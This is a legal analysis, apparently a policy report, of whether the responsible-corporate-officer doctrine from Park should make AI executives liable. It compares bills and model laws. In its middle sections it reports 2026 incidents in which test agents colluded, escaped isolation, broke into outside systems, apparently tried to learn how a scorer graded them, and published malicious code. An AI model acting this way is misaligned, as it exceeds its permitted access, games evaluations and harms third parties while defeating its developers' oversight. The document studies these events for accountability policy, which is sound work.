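It is unclear how much fault Hawley thinks should be required to hold a developer liable. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that he stated the principle at the hearing as "if you break it, you pay for it". Taken literally, that is strict liability, which Ohm also urged Congress to adopt for AI developers. But Roll Call says that Hawley planned to make AI companies liable for reckless design. The account by 葉 uses the phrase "should have known", which normally means a third standard, negligence. A developer that never considered whether its agent could hack might be negligent without being reckless, because recklessness usually requires awareness of the risk.

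Murphy said that executives should be punished too and might even go to jail. The hacking law applies to individuals as well as companies. However, the terms that 葉 reports mention operators and developers, not officers, so prosecutors would probably have to show that an executive had personally met the conditions. Prosecutors could ask a court to extend *Park* to the new offense, but some hacking crimes carry ten years or more in prison, and judges would be reluctant to convict an executive of such a crime solely because of their position.

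Other AI bills in Congress apply mainly to companies. The GUARD Act would impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urge them to harm themselves. The Judiciary Committee passed it unanimously in April 2026 (Senator Hawley's office, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced a year before the hacking bill, would let people bring product liability claims over harmful AI systems (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

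The Corporate Executive Accountability Act, which Senator Elizabeth Warren introduced in 2019, dealt with executives much more directly but never became law. It was not about AI, but its threshold of $1 billion in annual revenue would now include the largest AI developers. According to an analysis on JD Supra, the bill would have made it a federal misdemeanor for an executive officer to negligently permit a violation by the company, or negligently fail to prevent or remedy one. The violation could be any state or federal crime, or a civil violation that affected the health, safety, finances or personal data of enough people.

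Warren's bill would have made executives liable only if the company was first convicted or found liable, or reached a settlement or similar agreement with the government. One objection, made in the analysis on JD Supra, is that an executive's guilt would then depend on what other people did months or years later. Congress could partly fix this by making the company's conviction a precondition for charging the executive instead of a part of the crime. The more practical objection is that an executive would escape liability if the company went to trial and won. Dotterweich might have gone free under the bill, because the jury that convicted him did not convict his company.

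### Two designs aimed at companies

Darryl Slabe, a research fellow at ERA Cambridge and a former lawyer in Australia's public sector, wants Congress to create a failure-to-prevent offense for AI companies (*Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, 2026). He cites *Dotterweich* and *Park* but leaves officers out of his proposal. A company would commit the offense if someone acting for it did a listed wrong, unless the company proved that it had reasonable safeguards. The United Kingdom already has such offenses for bribery, tax evasion and fraud.

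In the AI version, the system takes the place of the person acting for the company. Prosecutors would have to prove that the system's conduct caused harm above a statutory threshold and that the company had developed and deployed the system, including for internal use. The company would avoid conviction if it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent the system from causing or materially assisting such harm. Slabe describes this as, in substance, a negligence offense with the burden of persuasion on the defendant.

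Slabe prefers holding executives personally liable to extending respondeat superior, the rule that makes a company answerable for what its employees do within their jobs. The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis has proposed treating a company's AI roughly like an employee under that rule. Slabe objects that the rule takes no account of how good the company's safeguards were. Prosecutors would also have to fit the AI's behavior into an existing crime, and most crimes require a state of mind that an AI doesn't have. Diamantis would infer a guilty state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct, but such patterns may be hard to prove.

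Like *Park*, Slabe's proposal separates the harmful act from the question of fault, but the company would have to prove its defense rather than leave prosecutors to disprove it. It would only have to show reasonable care, though, not that prevention was impossible.

Slabe considers but rejects dropping the defense altogether. He cites the Supreme Court's reluctance to combine strict liability with heavy penalties, and argues that a conviction would carry less condemnation if a company could be convicted despite having done everything right. He also worries that such a rule would deter useful work, because AI has far more beneficial uses than, say, transporting nuclear waste does, and he expects that strict criminal liability would be hard to get through Congress. He is more open to strict liability in civil suits and for simple regulatory breaches, such as missing a reporting deadline.

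His proposed offense would affect executives only indirectly, through the damage a company's conviction does to their careers and reputations. This seems deliberate, since in Australia he led the introduction of workplace manslaughter offenses that carry up to 25 years in prison for officers when negligence causes a death.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (July 2026) is a model bill for state legislatures, written by a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. It would make frontier developers strictly liable in civil court for catastrophic harm, which it defines as any of the following:

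- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion in property damage within 12 months

Under the bill, victims could sue, and a state attorney general could seek civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no cap for harm to critical infrastructure. Defendants could not escape liability by showing that the model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly. The bill also contains nothing like the powerlessness defense, so in that respect it is stricter than *Park*.

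The bill might also make executives liable, although it never mentions them. It defines a frontier AI developer as a "person" that conducted or directed a very large training run and that develops, maintains or controls a frontier model. The definition also covers any person that controls such a developer, is controlled by it or shares common control with it "through day-to-day managerial authority" over developing, training, evaluating or releasing AI models. A chief executive who decides when to train and release models appears to fit. The exceptions support this reading, because one excludes an "individual member of a governing body" who lacks such authority, and the bill would have little need for it if individuals could never be liable.

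But the clause may not apply to individuals. Lawyers normally use this language about control for parent companies and subsidiaries, and the bill later repeats the phrase about managerial authority in a passage about such companies. The clause also covers people whom the developer controls, so if it applies to individuals, it would seem to make an ordinary engineer liable for a catastrophe, which the drafters are very unlikely to have wanted. A court could decide either way, though a plaintiff would have a reasonable argument for suing the chief executive.

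The bill lets victims recover the whole loss from any one liable developer, so an executive held liable as a developer could in theory owe billions of dollars. But the company could agree to pay on the executive's behalf, because the bill cancels such promises only when they come from someone other than a frontier developer.

### How close the proposals come to *Park*

The table compares the proposals with the food and drug misdemeanor.

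| Proposal | Who is liable | For what conduct | Mental state | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Park* (existing law) | Officers with power over the violation | Not preventing or correcting a food or drug violation | None, though some judges require negligence | Up to a year in prison and a fine; more for repeat offenses |
| Tsetis | AI executives | Releasing dangerous systems, neglecting safety teams, hiding problems | Mostly knowledge | Civil or criminal, left open |
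| Baker in Resilience | AI companies and the people who run them | Pushing ahead without necessary safeguards | Whatever existing crimes require | Damages, possibly jail |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Any person or entity | Developing, possessing, funding or deploying banned AI | Recklessness or intent | Up to 20 years in prison; dissolution for companies |
| Hawley-Murphy bill | Operators and developers of AI agents | Hacking by their agents | Knowledge for operators; knew or should have known for developers | Civil and criminal liability |
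| Warren's 2019 bill | Executive officers of companies with over $1 billion in revenue | Permitting or not preventing the company's violation | Negligence | Misdemeanor penalties |
| Slabe | Companies | Not preventing serious harm by their AI | None to prove; reasonable precautions are a defense | Criminal conviction, possibly with court-ordered reforms |
| Future of Life Institute | Frontier developers, possibly including executives | Catastrophic harm by their models | None | Damages and civil penalties |

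None of the AI proposals copies *Park*. To do so, a legislature would have to make some AI safety failure a crime that requires no mens rea and let courts convict any officer who had the power to prevent it. Warren's bill comes closest, since it would punish officers for violations they failed to prevent. Its negligence standard matches the way Judge Gruender read *Park* in the DeCosters' appeal, but Warren added the requirement of a conviction or settlement.

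Slabe borrows part of the doctrine's structure and applies it to companies. The Future of Life Institute's bill also does not require fault, but it draws on the civil law on abnormally dangerous activities. The proposals by Tsetis and Baker and the two pending criminal bills share only the doctrine's aim of holding people inside a company responsible for the harm it does. A small amendment could bring the Hawley-Murphy bill much closer to the doctrine. If Congress defined "person" to include any responsible corporate officer, as it did in the Clean Water Act, an executive could be guilty of failing to control an AI agent that the executive should have known was able to hack.

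## Whether the reasons for the doctrine hold for AI

Congress or a state legislature could write an AI version of the *Park* doctrine in a few lines. Whether it should depends on whether the reasons that persuaded the Supreme Court about drugs and warehouses are also true of AI. The case that they are has six premises:

1. There is an underlying offense for the executive to answer for.
2. The people at risk cannot protect themselves.
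3. The industry knows what care to take.
4. The executive could have prevented the violation.
5. The penalty is light enough to do without mens rea.
6. Personal liability brings problems to the top of the company sooner.

Several incidents in 2026, in which AI systems under test broke into other people's computers, offer a fairly good way to check these premises.

### The 2026 incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. METR, an outside evaluator invited by OpenAI, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages although OpenAI meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks, and they seem to have attacked mainly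 to learn how an automated scorer would grade them.

OpenAI had some warning. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know that the agents had built a message board. Staff repaired the affected system and testing resumed. By July 8 the agents had a new message board, and three days later they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

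The news prompted Anthropic to review about 141,000 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic's Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organizations. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January. The company had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected, and neither Anthropic nor the firm that built the tests had noticed. In the incident that worries Anthropic most, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in the hour or so it was online.

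### The underlying offense

Park's conviction rested on food adulterated by rodents in a warehouse, a violation that required no intent. The 2026 break-ins involve no such violation. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits *intentionally* accessing a computer without authorization, which nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic seems to have done, and an AI system is not a legal person that prosecutors could charge. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) treats whether a company could be liable under the act when the intruder is an autonomous agent as an open question.

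Above the Law, a legal news site, argues more confidently that the models were trying to get into Hugging Face on purpose, and that this is what matters under the statute. That describes the models' actions fairly, but a prosecutor would still have to attribute their purpose to the company or to a person. A recent decision in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity makes this harder. As Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) explains, the court held on the facts before it that the user, not the AI tool, "accesses" a website. In an internal test, the user is presumably the developer, whose staff did not mean to enter anyone else's computers.

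So the first premise is probably false under current law, but a legislature could make it true by creating a strict liability offense. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) favors such offenses for developers whose systems harm the public. He argues that otherwise nobody may be responsible, because an AI has no guilty mind and its developers cannot predict what it will do. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) would work with existing doctrines and use evidence about how a system operates, including its safety features, to trace harm back to human choices. Their method could help prove negligence, but prosecutors would not need it for a strict liability offense.

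The offense would have to be narrow, because no one can observe that a model is "unsafe" the way an inspector can see mouse droppings or an investigator can usually establish whether a program entered someone else's server.

### A public that cannot protect itself

Frankfurter's point about a helpless public seems to apply even more strongly to AI than to drugs. Dotterweich's customers had at least chosen to buy a product, but Hugging Face and the organizations that Anthropic's models entered had no part in the tests. The two that Anthropic first managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

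These organizations could partly protect themselves, since they ran their own computer security. Anthropic's models got in with basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, which the owners could have fixed. But OpenAI's agents also exploited previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software, which are much harder to defend against.

The public also cannot always rely on victims to sue. Hugging Face worked with OpenAI to repair the damage rather than sue, which Slabe considers a rational choice for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry.

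The premise is weaker for people who use AI and can check what it tells them. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes how New York City's chatbot for businesses told them they could legally serve cheese that a rat had nibbled. A restaurant owner could have looked up the rule. The diners could not have protected themselves, but food law already covers them, much as it covered Acme's customers.

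### Knowing what care to take

Keeping rats out of a warehouse takes effort but no research, while making an AI system behave well is still a research problem. Anthropic's tests before release gave no warning of misbehavior this severe, and the company looked for but could not find a single cause of its model's biased reasoning.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. By September it had decided that the models had also dismissed evidence that their targets were real and had acted recklessly. Anthropic calls the field "unsettled science". If a leading developer revises its explanation within two months, a jury would struggle to decide what its chief executive should have done.

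But Anthropic did not need to solve that research problem to prevent the break-ins. It believes none of the four would have happened if the test environments had been offline, as it intended. It also says checking for internet access before the tests and monitoring the logs during them would have helped. These precautions are much more like closing the gap under a warehouse door than solving a research problem.

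A sensible AI offense would therefore cover only clear duties, such as reporting incidents, obtaining audits and isolating dangerous tests. Slabe accepts strict liability for failing to report incidents or obtain audits. Legislatures would first have to create some of these duties. Slabe cites a Lawfare analysis that concluded that the new state AI laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in.

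Isolation is harder to define than reporting. OpenAI meant to keep its agents off the internet, but it let them install software through an internal service that had a limited connection, and the agents got out through that service. A law could forbid any direct or indirect connection. This would make some tests less realistic, and Anthropic thinks the field needs to discuss how to weigh realism against risk.

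An executive could perform all these duties and still release a dangerous model. That is a weakness, but it would be worse to convict people, without proof of fault, for failing to solve an open scientific problem.

### The power to prevent a failure

AI systems often surprise the people who build them. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* observes that this unpredictability "arguably shields" developers from liability for crimes that require knowledge or willfulness. Even recklessness can be hard to prove. An Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people, although prosecutors argued that the company's executives knew about the design flaw.

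Surprise is a much weaker excuse under *Park*, because the test is what the officer could have prevented with the highest standard of foresight. Starr should have expected mice from the plowed field, even if he could not predict which hole they would use. Similarly, an executive can expect that agents with hacking skills may try to escape without knowing which flaw they will exploit.

California makes a similar point in its November 2026 civil suit against OpenAI, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). This may be a good answer to the charge that OpenAI was unusually careless, but it makes a claim of surprise harder to defend, because labs should expect a problem they all have.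 Monroy warns companies in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat unexpected AI behavior as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards.

Executives can also stop training a model. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI did so after the break-in. OpenAI also delayed the release of its next model. In the Maui warehouse case, the government proposed a rule under which even the power to suspend operations counts as power to prevent a violation. That rule would nearly always defeat the defense, since a company can prevent every failure of a model by not training it.

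That rule seems too strict. Park could have kept rats away from Acme's food by closing the warehouses, so under it Burger's exception for the impossible would almost never have applied. A fairer rule would consider the executive's power to stop a particular test after a warning, but not the power to leave the business. Some people would answer that a company that cannot train a model safely should leave the business. They may be right, but then the legislature should ban or license the training itself rather than leave the decision to a jury after something has gone wrong.

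An executive may lose the power to prevent harm before the harm occurs. Researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Farrar interviewed, compare AI systems and their creators to dogs and their owners. They say regulators might struggle to hold anyone accountable for damage by a dangerous system that its creators no longer control. Under *Park*, the loss of control would not excuse an executive who could have prevented it.

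### Light penalties and catastrophic harm

Park paid a $250 fine and faced at most a year in prison on each count. An AI misdemeanor with similar penalties would fit the tradition of public welfare offenses reasonably well, but the Sanders-Casar bill's maximum sentence of 20 years would not.

A light penalty looks absurd next to the harms that worry people most. An executive with a fortune in company stock would hardly notice a fine of a few thousand dollars. California's suit seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), but the defendants are two OpenAI entities, not individuals. A long prison sentence would do nothing for people who had already died in a catastrophe, and it might not deter an executive who sincerely believed the catastrophe would not happen.

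The best reply is that an AI law, like the food law, could punish a missed report or a test with an open internet connection before anyone was hurt. A modest penalty for a near miss may do more good than a severe one after a disaster, if prosecutors bring such cases. They seldom have under the food and drug law. Legislatures could keep long sentences for executives who knowingly or recklessly endanger people.

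A legislature might also want to bar convicted executives from running an AI company, much as the Purdue executives' convictions kept them out of federal health programs. But a ban that ends someone's career is not a light penalty, so it would again raise the problem of punishing executives without proof of fault.

### Getting bad news to the top

When a crime requires knowledge, an executive who doesn't know about a problem can be legally safer than one who does. *Park* removes that advantage, which may be the best reason to apply the doctrine to AI. At OpenAI, one team saw the warning signs in May, but the leaders who responded in July did not know what that team had seen. Personally liable executives would have a strong reason to make sure such warnings reached them.

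Executives would also have a reason to keep the reports from reaching anyone else. Anthropic found its incidents by searching its own records, and some might otherwise never have been discovered. A chief executive who could be prosecuted for each intrusion might decide not to order such a search, because although ignorance is no defense under *Park*, prosecutors cannot charge a violation that nobody discovers.

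METR's investigators knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and wrote that this affected some of their judgment calls in drafting and redacting the report, though they stand by its conclusions. Anthropic describes its own review as part of a "blameless postmortem culture", in which staff look for causes instead of people to blame. That culture would be hard to maintain if prosecutors were expected to use the results.

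But companies may hold information back even without this threat. California alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27. A law could reduce the incentive to conceal by punishing failure to report an intrusion more heavily than the intrusion itself, and by protecting executives who report promptly.

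Scapegoating is a smaller worry, and the doctrine might reduce it. When a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors charged the backup driver, not the company or its engineers. Under *Park*, attention shifts to the people with authority. A company could try to get around this by giving a junior manager an impressive title, but that manager would lack the "power commensurate with that responsibility" that Burger said responsible officers have.

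The concern about overcaution is harder to dismiss. A company could avoid liability for losing control of a hacking test by not running the test, so a strict offense could discourage tests that reveal dangerous abilities. Legislatures would probably have to require these tests as well as punish losses of control.

Burger's opinion quotes *Smith v. California* (1959) for the idea that the law may make food distributors "the strictest censors of their merchandise". But in *Smith*, the Court struck down strict criminal liability for booksellers who stocked obscene books, because frightened sellers would also stop carrying lawful ones. An escaped hacking agent seems more like bad food, but a chatbot's answers are more like books, which is another reason to keep the offense narrow.

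### Three hypothetical executives

Suppose a state makes it a misdemeanor for a company to let an AI system under test enter an outside computer without the owner's permission. The offense requires no mens rea, and courts apply *Park* to the company's officers. Each of the three hypothetical executives below works for a company that has committed this offense because its agent entered a stranger's server.

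The first hypothetical executive is in charge of all research. In May she learns that an agent has reached the internet during a test. She tells the head of infrastructure to fix the problem, hears that he has done so, and lets testing resume without asking anyone to check. In July another agent reaches the internet in a similar way. She had authority over the tests and could have kept them paused until someone verified the fix, so she is almost certainly guilty.

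Delegation would not protect her, just as it did not protect Park. His prosecutor told the jury that at some point Park had to be responsible for a system that kept failing. She would probably be guilty even under Judge Gruender's reading of *Park*, which requires negligence.

The second hypothetical executive runs a company with sound safeguards. Outside auditors have checked its test environment, staff watch every test live, and any engineer can stop a test. An agent escapes anyway, through a flaw nobody knew about, and the staff shut it down within minutes. The executive clearly had authority, so his case depends on whether he had the power to prevent the escape. Unlike Hata or Starr, he could offer real evidence that he was powerless to prevent it, and the prosecution would then have to prove that he wasn't.

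Prosecutors might point to a second barrier he could have installed. If the barrier would have worked, a court that strictly followed Burger's words could convict him even though he had taken reasonable care, while a court that required negligence would acquit him. If nothing short of canceling the test would have worked, the result would depend on the question the Maui case left open. The quick shutdown might persuade prosecutors not to charge him, but it is less useful as a defense because the agent had already entered the server.

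The third hypothetical executive is the chief safety officer. She writes the company's public safety reports and advises on tests but cannot start, change or stop them. She is not guilty, despite her title, because she had no authority over the activity that led to the violation. Under *Park*, knowing that the test was dangerous would not make up for that lack of authority. The answer would probably change if company rules let her stop a test, even if she had never used that power, since unused authority was enough in *Iverson*.
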